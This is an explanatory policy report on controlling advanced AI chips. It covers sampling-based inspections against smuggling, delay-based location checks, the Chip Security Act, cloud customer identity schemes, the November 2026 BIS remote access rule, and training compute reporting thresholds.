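A second proposal would have BIS require a licence or a report for large orders. To get easy approval, the seller would have to screen the customer. The seller might have to visit the buyer's premises before or after shipment, have staff in the United States approve the sale, and require the buyer by contract to get a licence before reselling. A visit to the Bangkok company in the Supermicro case could have exposed the alleged scheme.

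BIS could not do many more checks abroad by itself. In 2021 it made only about 1,000 end-use checks worldwide, covering every kind of controlled good. Fist and Grunewald therefore wanted the US government to use trade agreements to persuade nine governments, most of them in Southeast Asia, to run their own checks with American training.

They asked Congress for about $57 million a year on top of BIS's existing budget. The registry and inspections would take $10 million to $12 million, mostly for 33 staff. The remaining $45 million would go towards modernising BIS's enforcement, as CSIS had recommended. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $57 million would buy about 1,800 chips.

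### How many chips to inspect

The inspections did not have to find every smuggled chip, only to reveal whether smuggling was happening on a large scale. That takes surprisingly few inspections. Let S be the number of chips in the registry and N the number that smugglers have taken. A chip picked at random is still in legal hands with probability 1 − N/S. If inspectors pick n chips, the probability that they miss every smuggled one is

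(1 − N/S)^n

To have a probability p of finding at least one, inspectors need this to be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives the paper's formula:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

Fist and Grunewald estimated that 1 million controlled chips had been exported by 2023, and wanted 90 percent confidence of noticing if 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, were missing. The number of inspections required is n = ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) = −2.303 / −0.01005, or 229. Repeating this every six months would require BIS to make about 460 inspections a year, which Fist and Grunewald rounded to one chip in 2,000 a year.

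The formula depends only on the share of chips that are missing. To detect a 1 percent loss, inspectors need to sample 229 chips, whether the stock is 1 million or 100 million. To detect a fixed number of missing chips, such as 10,000, they need a larger sample as the stock grows, because those chips make up a smaller share of it.

### What a pilot would have found

The number of controlled chips outside the United States is hard to establish. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025 is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, which implies a world stock of about 22 million H100e. Many of those chips never left the United States, so 3 percent is a rough lower limit on the smuggled share of exported chips. Using the world stock therefore overstates the number of inspections needed.

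| Case | Share missing | Inspections for 90 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS example, 2023 | 1 percent | 229 |
| Epoch AI, low end (290,000 H100e) | 1.3 percent | 174 |
| Epoch AI, median (660,000 H100e) | 3 percent | 76 |
| Epoch AI, high end (1.6 million H100e) | 7.3 percent | 30 |

These figures treat a share of computing power as a share of chips, which is right only if smuggled chips are about as powerful as the average chip. If they are, BIS could have detected smuggling even at the low end of Epoch AI's range with fewer inspections than the paper's example required. Fist and Grunewald thought a pilot using some of BIS's existing end-use checks would cost less than $1 million.

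A pilot run only in 2024 might have been less successful. At the low end of the later CNAS estimate, 17,000 chips were smuggled that year. If the registry had already held 10 million chips, the size that the 2023 paper expected it to reach later, 460 inspections would have had only a 54 percent chance of finding at least one smuggled chip. At the median estimate of 136,000 smuggled chips, they would almost certainly have found several.

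Finding one missing chip would not have shown how many were missing. If 3 percent of chips were missing, 229 inspections would find about seven of them, enough to show only that the true share was between 1 and 6 percent. Epoch AI's range is about as wide. Inspecting 1,000 chips, which would take as many checks as all the end-use checks BIS made in 2021, would have narrowed the estimate to between 2 and 4 percent. More importantly, the estimate would not have depended on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected, which makes the existing estimates so uncertain.

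### What the formula assumes

All of this assumes that owners report honestly to the registry. A smuggler could report smuggled chips as broken and destroyed. At the paper's failure rate of 5 percent a year, owners of 10 million chips would truthfully report 500,000 failures annually, more than the number of chips Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2025. To tell false reports from real ones, BIS would have to see the broken chips or have the manufacturer confirm their return.

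The formula also assumes that inspectors pick individual chips at random. If they instead picked companies with equal probability, they could easily miss a single buyer with tens of thousands of chips. Inspectors must also identify each chip, because replica servers like those in the Supermicro case might fool someone who only counts machines but should fail an electronic identity check.

Finally, the formula treats every chip as equally likely to go missing. Fist and Grunewald suggested relaxing this assumption by inspecting trusted cloud companies less often and exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer. Both exceptions now look risky, because the Aperia case involves an official Nvidia cloud partner and the shell companies in Fist and Grunewald's 2025 model bought small lots.

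CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, disagrees with the 2023 scheme on method, rating mail-in inspections below physical visits and automatic location checks. Feldgoise told Emily Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that mail-in checks fall short on security. In the team's simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the automatic checks. That comparison covers only the number of leads for investigators. A few hundred well-chosen visits could still be good value for estimating how much smuggling there is.

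### Security features on the chip

A registry records where a chip should be and who owns it. Muehlhauser wanted the chip itself to help enforce the rules, but his April 2023 list did not explain how the chip's security features would work.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit had described one possible design a month earlier, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It was meant to let a government, or a rival country, confirm that nobody was using large numbers of chips for a forbidden training run. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep its own record of the training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to account for the weights recorded on them. They could check the answer by repeating short stretches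 of the training and comparing the results.

Shavit's scheme uses the same sampling logic as the CNAS inspections and also needs something like a chip registry, since a developer could evade it by using chips that inspectors didn't know about. It is far more ambitious than export enforcement because it would verify what chips do as well as where they are. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives the general idea some support. It found that, even on pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify many possible AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, although verifying some would require major investment in new equipment.

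Legislators have concentrated on a much narrower feature, which reports roughly where a chip is.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

GPS is poorly suited to verifying where chips are because its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. The main alternative, usually called ping-based or delay-based location verification, relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

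A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × speed of the signal

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Singapore contacts a chip that should be in a data centre just across the border in Malaysia, and the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds. Because the signal has to travel both ways, the chip is within 500 kilometres, or 750 if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip therefore isn't in China, since even the Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away and a reply from there by fibre would take at least 20 milliseconds.

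A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may have moved or the network may be busy. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near its landmark but cannot by itself show that a chip is in China. It is hard to cheat because a smuggler can add delay but can't remove it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes the method as harder to fake than GPS and, although much less precise, precise enough for export controls. Precision matters more near a border. Hanoi, for example, is less than 200 kilometres from China, so only a very fast reply to a landmark there would rule China out.

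The signature is the weak point, because someone who extracted a chip's secret key could have a machine beside the landmark answer for the chip while it worked in Shenzhen. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline. A missing response would be a reason to investigate, but broken chips and chips in isolated data centres don't respond either. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that the method reveals little about chips that are in transit or in a warehouse and not yet installed. It suggests using signal delay for the first check and sending inspectors, or asking for a video tour, when something looks wrong.

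Location checks would also not have detected a problem when Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, because those chips stayed where they were supposed to be. The checks would have been much more useful for the 50,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia's auditors could not find. With a working system, Nvidia could have contacted each chip and learned within a day which ones still responded from the right country.

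IAPS estimated that a software-only system for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It thought the system would work better alongside a central registry. CSET called the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It wanted an independent organisation to run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, and a single body to know where every chip should be, even after several resales.

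### What governments and Nvidia did

CSET's advice implies that no single body had that information in September 2026, almost three years after Fist and Grunewald proposed a registry. Congress had come closer to requiring location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. According to CSIS, it would require high-performance chips to have a security mechanism before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

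The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certification by American companies that keep control of their chips, and signal-delay checks as options, and allows the Commerce Department to accept others. This flexibility fits CSET's recommendation to let companies experiment before BIS settles on one method, but it also means the act might never lead to automatic checks.

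Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds two faults in the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced, so a company might have time to arrange what the auditors see. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the first criticism concerns a condition that the CNAS sampling scheme also depended on. At the pace Epoch AI estimated for 2025, smugglers would move another 280,000 chips during a year's delay.

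*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that by July 2026 senators planned to include the act and two other chip bills in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The scandal over Jensen Huang and Alice Huang then gave the act new momentum. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, saw a growing consensus for limits on chip exports. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three chip bills to the defence bill. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, but it was not yet law.

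Nvidia had meanwhile built much of the technology itself. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* explains that the software relies on security functions already present in Nvidia's processors. Smugglers can choose not to install it, though honest data-centre operators may find it useful.

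The software makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in the matter and has no written confirmation from Nvidia. But Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

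American investigators have also used a cruder method, hiding tracking devices in selected shipments that they thought were likely to end up in China, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. These devices can help prosecutors build a case, but they provide no information about shipments that nobody suspected, which random inspections would have covered.

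Complaints about BIS's resources continued throughout. Its core budget rose only about 2.5 percent in real terms between 2020 and 2023, while its duties grew greatly. Its enforcement budget later shrank. In March 2026 FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, was still arguing that the bureau could not keep up with the scale of diversion. Automatic checks would produce more leads, but BIS would need investigators to follow them up.

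### Back doors and foreign trust

Nvidia opposes the bill with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Any feature that lets an outsider communicate with a chip could contain a flaw that hackers exploit, and a remote shutdown switch would be an especially attractive target. Supporters answer that a location check needs only a short signed reply, which reveals neither the chip's exact position nor the data it processes.

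The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that the bill may not be interpreted as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function. This stops the government from using the bill to demand kill switches but does not ban them.

In 2025 Foster planned a bill that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters. In November 2026 he said he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year, requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip. That is close to what Muehlhauser had in mind, and it gives critics some reason to see location checks as a first step towards remote control, although the present bill stops well short of that.

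The other worry is that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips. Hoefer (*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, 2025) warned that tracking was not yet viable and could do more harm than good while Washington was negotiating AI deals with other governments. Beijing's summons to Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 shows that such suspicion can hurt a company even when it denies the allegation. The summons is weaker evidence of what tracking would do, because Beijing raised the matter before any tracking law existed and had its own reasons to promote Chinese chips.

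Customers in Malaysia or the Gulf have fewer alternatives. Huawei makes far too few chips to replace Nvidia's, so for now a buyer who dislikes location checks can't get large quantities elsewhere. That could change by about 2030 if Huawei's output grows as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic case.

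## Identity checks for cloud customers and the remote access rule

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, but not who is using it over the internet. Until November 2026 the user's identity mattered little under American law, because Chinese companies were allowed to rent H100s even though they could not legally buy them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out in May that they could even rent chips in data centres inside the United States.

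The remote access gap is older than the chip controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces it to January 2009, when BIS advised that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network. BIS confirmed that opinion in 2014 and left it in place when it restricted chip shipments in October 2022.

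By 2023 the remote access gap was publicly known. A House bill that July would have barred companies from supporting remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. In October, CNAS's *The Cloud Can Solve America’s AI Problems* (2023) argued that the chip controls stopped harmless commercial buyers but not anyone determined to train a dangerous model, who could smuggle chips or use the cloud legally. Egan and Heim published their scheme for checking cloud customers the same month.

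### The scheme of October 2023

Under the scheme, cloud companies would keep a running total of the operations each customer performed and begin identity checks as the total approached a threshold, the amount needed to train a model like GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Egan and Heim cited an estimated training cost of $50 million, so the checks would fall on customers who could afford the checks, and only a handful of models would have qualified in 2023. The government would review the threshold regularly and lower it if better algorithms made a given amount of compute more dangerous, or raise it if society became better at coping with the risks.

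Cloud companies could do the counting with information they already had, because they bill by the chip-hour:

total operations = chips × seconds × top speed of each chip × share of top speed achieved

A customer who rented 8,700 H100s for 90 days and ran them at 30 percent of their top 16-bit speed would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations. The cloud company could estimate this total without looking at the customer's data or code, but it would have to assume the 30 percent.

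Egan and Heim suggested warning customers at 50 and 80 percent of the compute threshold and cutting off access for any who reached it without passing the identity checks. They expected few borderline cases, since frontier developers use far more compute than anyone else and usually have to negotiate with a sales team to reserve thousands of chips.

The cloud company would collect the customer's registration documents, the names of its directors and the identities of its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The company would check these against government registries, and ask what the computing was for and whether the customer planned to sublet any of it.

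The cloud provider would then report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible warning signs included being on the Entity List, having directors with ties to research institutes in a country of concern, receiving funding of unclear origin and sending large amounts of data to such a country. Another was a request for much more compute than the best current models needed. Reports of such requests would alert the government to a possible jump in AI capability wherever the customer came from, so the scheme would serve domestic safety as well as export control.

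Very few customers would be refused service outright. Organisations on the Entity List would need a licence to rent above the threshold, but other Chinese companies could keep renting once they passed the checks. Egan and Heim wanted the government to find out how Chinese customers used American compute before it restricted more of them.

One argument for waiting to restrict cloud access was that cloud companies could cut off a customer as soon as the government found a reason to. Exported chips can't be cut off this way, and a buyer can combine small, harmless-looking lots into a large cluster.

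Customers might evade the scheme in the same way that some bank customers evaded the rules that inspired it. American banks have to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their deposits into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. An AI developer could break a project into pieces below the threshold, spread it over several cloud companies or rent through shell companies. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information about such customers, although competition law might prevent this.

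The experience of banks had also shown that a duty to report achieves little without penalties. Many banks neglected that duty from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Egan and Heim therefore wanted heavy penalties. They also wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme.

### Attempts to close the gap

The legal basis for identity checks dates from January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, mainly as a defence against hackers. In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule to carry out that order, along with a reporting duty from President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

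The proposal reached far more small customers than Egan and Heim's scheme because its identity checks had no compute threshold, but it did not cover American customers. BIS had not issued a final version when Biden left office a year later, and Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back. In May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* still identified no cloud company that told the government how much compute its Chinese customers used.

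A narrow know-your-customer (KYC) duty did take effect, but for Chinese recipients of US chips. When BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, it required the recipients to apply "rigorous" KYC procedures so that organisations barred from buying the chips could not use them remotely (Federal Register, 2026). A data centre in China that buys H200s under licence must screen the people who use them, while American cloud companies have no comparable general duty.

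Congress worked on the gap separately through the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control law to remote access, so that BIS could require a licence for renting out a chip as well as for shipping one. The House passed a version in 2024, but it went no further. The House passed the bill again on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

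### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Nobody has published a count of rented chips, and the available estimates are rough. According to the May 2026 post on cloud rentals, which used Epoch AI data, American cloud companies had about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) sold since 2022. If Chinese customers rented 5 percent of those 16 million, they would have 800,000 H100e, somewhat fewer than the 904,000 that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese chipmakers have supplied.

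ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e for China includes rented chips, so their number can also be estimated by subtraction. Subtracting domestic chips, legal imports (about 450,000 H100e) and smuggled chips (about 415,000) leaves roughly 1 million. With Epoch AI's higher estimate for smuggling, the remainder is closer to 800,000. Either result could easily be off by several hundred thousand, because it includes the errors in all the other figures.

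Known deals make a number of this size believable. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, arranged to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, according to Awesome Capital's *ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* (2026). These are equivalent to about 90,000 H100s. They would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani had only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* (2026) reports that the chips were to stay and run in Malaysia. A smaller Chinese company, INF Tech, rented 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

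These deals were part of a much larger expansion. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) counted about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in Malaysia alone, enough to run 2.4 million H100s. The Carnegie Endowment put cloud companies' investment in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion, and said that Chinese customers had reserved much of the compute for five to seven years. At the same unit price as ByteDance's cluster, $21 billion would buy about 750,000 H100e. Some of that capacity was not yet built and some was for other customers, so the investment fits an estimate in the hundreds of thousands of H100e better than one of a million.

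Even the lower part of that range would make renting similar in scale to smuggling, which Epoch AI estimated at 660,000 H100e through 2025. Renting was also much easier, since the customer broke no law and did not have to hide a data centre.

Much of this use was commercial, but the Carnegie Endowment found at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. The 2023 scheme would have required large customers of this kind to identify themselves, but would have restricted only those on the Entity List.

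### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its remote access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally drafts such rules and then consults other departments. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this rule and directed BIS to issue it. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of blocking action on Megaspeed for months. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026), McGuire, a former State Department official, concluded that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end".

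The rule still does not make renting an export. It controls the chips that a data centre needs in order to have something to rent. Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export a controlled chip, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country if the company knows that two things are true:

- the chip will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies direct or indirect access to computing power;
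- the amount of computing power exceeds 12,000,000 TPP.

"Chinese companies" here means those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The rule treats companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo the same way. BIS decides on applications case by case, and operators and exporters have to investigate whether anyone in these countries owns or controls a customer.

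If a data centre bought its chips for another purpose but later starts to provide that much compute to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if someone else originally imported the chips. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers. Export rules often disregard small amounts of American content in foreign goods, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this exception is unavailable here.

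Operators must also add up the capacity of data centres whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as if they were one facility. An operator that kept 500 H100s for Chinese customers at each of two such sites would have to count all 1,000.

Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Chips already on their way when the rule took effect could still arrive until 21 December. The same document repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and required licences for chip exports to five countries where BIS considers diversion likely.

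BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a user sees, saying that they do not pose the same threat to national security. This could be a large exception for ByteDance, since recommending videos is central to its business. The exemption is also hard to police. Egan and Heim had warned that a cloud company often cannot tell what a customer is computing, and that some companies deliberately design their services so that they cannot look. Network patterns and the arrangement of the chips offer clues, but a cloud company that wants to keep a customer has little reason to look for them.

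### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Reaching the limit takes 95 eight-chip servers, or 760 chips, which draw a little less than a megawatt before cooling. With the newer B200, it takes only about 300 chips. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia is more than a hundred times the limit, and INF Tech's is about seven times the limit.

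To find out how much training this capacity could support, one divides the TPP by the bit length of the numbers. Using the 16-bit format, 12,000,000 TPP equals 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. There are about 31.5 million seconds in a year, so at 30 percent of top speed the chips would perform

7.5 × 10^17 × 31.5 million × 0.3 ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP

in that time. This is roughly a third of the compute behind GPT-4, a model from early 2023. A company at the limit would need almost three years to match it and about 14 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve those times at best.

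Without a licence, one data centre therefore cannot rent a Chinese developer enough compute to train anything close to a leading model. Training a GPT-4-sized model in 90 days takes more than eleven times as many chips as the limit allows, so the limit looks stricter than it needs to be to prevent such training. BIS also wanted to restrict the running of advanced models, and 758 H100s can serve a finished model to many users. Egan and Heim had left the running of models out of their scheme for later study.

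Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme counted total operations, while the 2026 BIS rule limits the capacity available at any one time. A customer who rented 8,700 H100s for a week would have stayed far below the 2023 threshold but would exceed the BIS limit immediately. Capacity is also simpler to check, because an operator knows how many chips it has set aside for a customer before the customer uses them.

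Customers can still split purchases under either measure. It is unclear whether an operator must count all its Chinese customers together, because the preamble to the rule refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in others to "companies". If it must, shell companies in one data centre gain nothing by posing as separate customers.

A customer could still rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. This would work badly for training, because the chips constantly exchange data, and connecting the sites well enough to train a model would probably make them linked data centres. It would work much better for running a finished model, because each site could hold its own copies and answer users independently.

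### How the rule compares with the 2023 scheme

| | Egan and Heim, 2023 | BIS rule, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Training compute of GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 12,000,000 TPP, about 758 H100s |
| Whom the provider checks | Every customer near the threshold, including American ones | Customers who may have owners in China or another listed country |
| Who needs permission | Organisations on the Entity List | All companies based in those countries, above the threshold |
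| What the government learns | Identities and purposes of high-risk customers | What operators and exporters put in licence applications |
| Running finished models | Left for later | Covered, except for commercial recommenders |

The rule adopts a compute threshold and the concern with who really owns a customer. It differs mainly in requiring a licence for every large Chinese customer, whether or not there is evidence against that customer. According to BIS's press release, the rule aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to treat the two differently because rented access is easier to control.

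The licence requirement is not quite the blanket ban they opposed, because BIS reviews each application separately. If BIS approves most applications, the requirement will work much like a KYC scheme, in which a customer can rent computing power after explaining who it is and what it wants. If BIS refuses most of them, the requirement will differ little from a ban. No pattern of decisions was visible by early December.

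The domestic half of the 2023 scheme is missing. An American start-up could rent 50,000 H100s from an American cloud company without anyone having to verify its owners or tell the government. This matters little to someone who worries mainly about China, but Egan and Heim, like Muehlhauser, also wanted warning of dangerous models from any source. Reporting duties on developers could supply some of the same information, but only from developers who comply, whereas a cloud company's report would provide an independent check.

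The rule may not apply to data centres in the United States, even when their customers are Chinese. Its text covers data centres "wherever located", but a licence is needed only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. Selling an Nvidia chip to a data centre in Virginia is none of these, and the official summary of the rule refers to overseas data centres. On that reading, a Chinese company could still rent a large cluster in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could give BIS clearer authority over such rentals because it deals with access to the chip rather than its movement.

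### Selling and renting

The February deadline will be the first large test of the claim that rented access can be shut off. Egan and Heim were thinking mostly of American cloud companies, which have to obey American orders. Operators in Southeast Asia are a harder case, because Washington cannot disconnect ByteDance directly and would need Aolani to do it.

The US government can deny an operator more chips, a form of pressure that Egan and Heim also considered. This should work well on a company that wants to expand or needs Nvidia's next generation to stay competitive, but less well on one that already has all the chips it needs for a seven-year Chinese contract.

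Cutting off a customer also takes time, and the customer keeps what it has already computed. If ByteDance's Malaysian cluster were complete and ran at 30 percent of top speed, it could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations during the 90-day notice period, roughly ten times the training compute of GPT-4. ByteDance could then copy the trained model to China and run it there.

Renting still leaves the United States in a better position than selling, because a rented chip in Malaysia can later go to another customer. The provider also earns a steady income, and Chinese developers keep using American software, which gives them less reason to develop their own. These are good reasons to prefer rentals to sales like those of the H200, but weaker reasons to leave rentals unrestricted. The United States benefits from being able to cut off access only if someone monitors rentals for reasons to do so,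 and no law required such monitoring until November 2026.

### Objections and early effects

Lawyers' main complaint is that the new rule is unfair to operators that built data centres and signed long contracts in reliance on BIS's 2009 opinion. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule makes "significant but contestable" claims about the legal status of past deployments. If the government acted on those claims, a company could be penalised for business it had good reason to think was legal. The government has a stronger case for ending such contracts in future than for punishing companies over past ones.

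The commercial objection is that Washington is closing a system it had allowed for sound reasons. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the technology industry, argued that the Malaysian data centres resulted mostly from choices the US government had made. Patel and colleagues supported some restrictions but expected badly designed ones to damage American interests. Egan and Heim had feared that American companies would lose cloud customers and chip sales under a ban.

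AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises the article by Nanos and colleagues, reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business was delayed or cancelled as a result within about two weeks. Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused related loans. Singapore's government began consulting affected companies and said it did not condone the use of ties to Singapore to evade other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

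These reports do not separate the effect of the remote access limit from that of the new licence requirements for Southeast Asia, which could have stopped the shipments on their own. Some of the delayed business may also resume once companies have licences. But the banks' reaction suggests that the rule can influence operators before BIS punishes anyone, because a data centre that might lose its supply of chips is a risky borrower.

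SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to adapt by training models in China and running them abroad. Running them abroad is plausible because that work is easily divided among small sites. Training them in China is harder. TechSpot reported in 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance already did part of their large-scale training on clusters outside China, and to bring it back they would need chips that Huawei cannot yet make in sufficient numbers. If Beijing keeps holding back legal H200 imports, some of the demand that rentals used to meet is likely to go to smugglers.

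## Reporting thresholds for large training runs

The remote access rule lets the US government learn about large Chinese customers of overseas data centres, but not about what American developers are training. Two proposals from 2023 dealt with developers directly, and both could use a training compute threshold, a number of operations above which a model's developer has legal duties.

Muehlhauser's April list contained the stricter proposal of requiring licences for large clusters and frontier models. It also proposed incident reporting, and he thought a regulator could keep many of the reports confidential.

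*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed a more gradual approach in July 2023. Its 24 contributors, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks, did not all endorse every claim. It recommended that governments begin with safety standards, registration and reporting, so that officials would understand the industry before restricting it. Licences might follow, first for wide release of a model and perhaps later for training one, since thieves could steal a model before its release. American law already has similar rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens. The paper considered licences justified only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate. Requiring them for the models of 2023 could have been excessive.

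A licence to train has to depend on something the developer knows before training starts. The model cannot be tested yet, but developers plan their compute carefully in advance. Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold, or roughly $100 million of compute at 2023 prices. They expected better algorithms to make a fixed threshold less useful, so they suggested lowering it by formula as new models improved on standard tests, much as some sums in American law rise with inflation. They also worried that one developer might publish a model just below the threshold and another might train it further, so they suggested light rules for publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth as much compute.

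### Estimating training compute

There are two main ways to estimate how much compute went into a model. The first uses the number of parameters, which are the values the model learns, and the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations, so the total is about six:

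training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The second method multiplies chip time by chip speed, as cloud companies would have done to count a customer's operations under Egan and Heim's scheme. Meta reported about 31 million hours of H100 use. At an H100's top 16-bit speed of about 990 trillion operations per second, that comes to 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The two methods agree if the chips averaged about 35 percent of top speed, which is plausible for a run on thousands of chips.

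Many developers publish neither set of figures. Epoch AI then estimates a model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. When it checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly placed the model above the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Outsiders can therefore identify models far above a threshold, but for close cases a regulator needs the developer's own records.

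### The American order

President Biden's order of October 2023 required the developers it covered to report training runs above 10^26 operations, explain how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

The order's separate threshold for clusters covered anyone with a single data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second and linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 100,000 H100s reach that speed with 16-bit numbers. At 30 percent of top speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in 39 days. The cluster rule could therefore have revealed who was able to train a covered model quickly, whatever they said about their plans. It would have missed a developer with 25,000 H100s, who could have performed the same number of operations in about five months.

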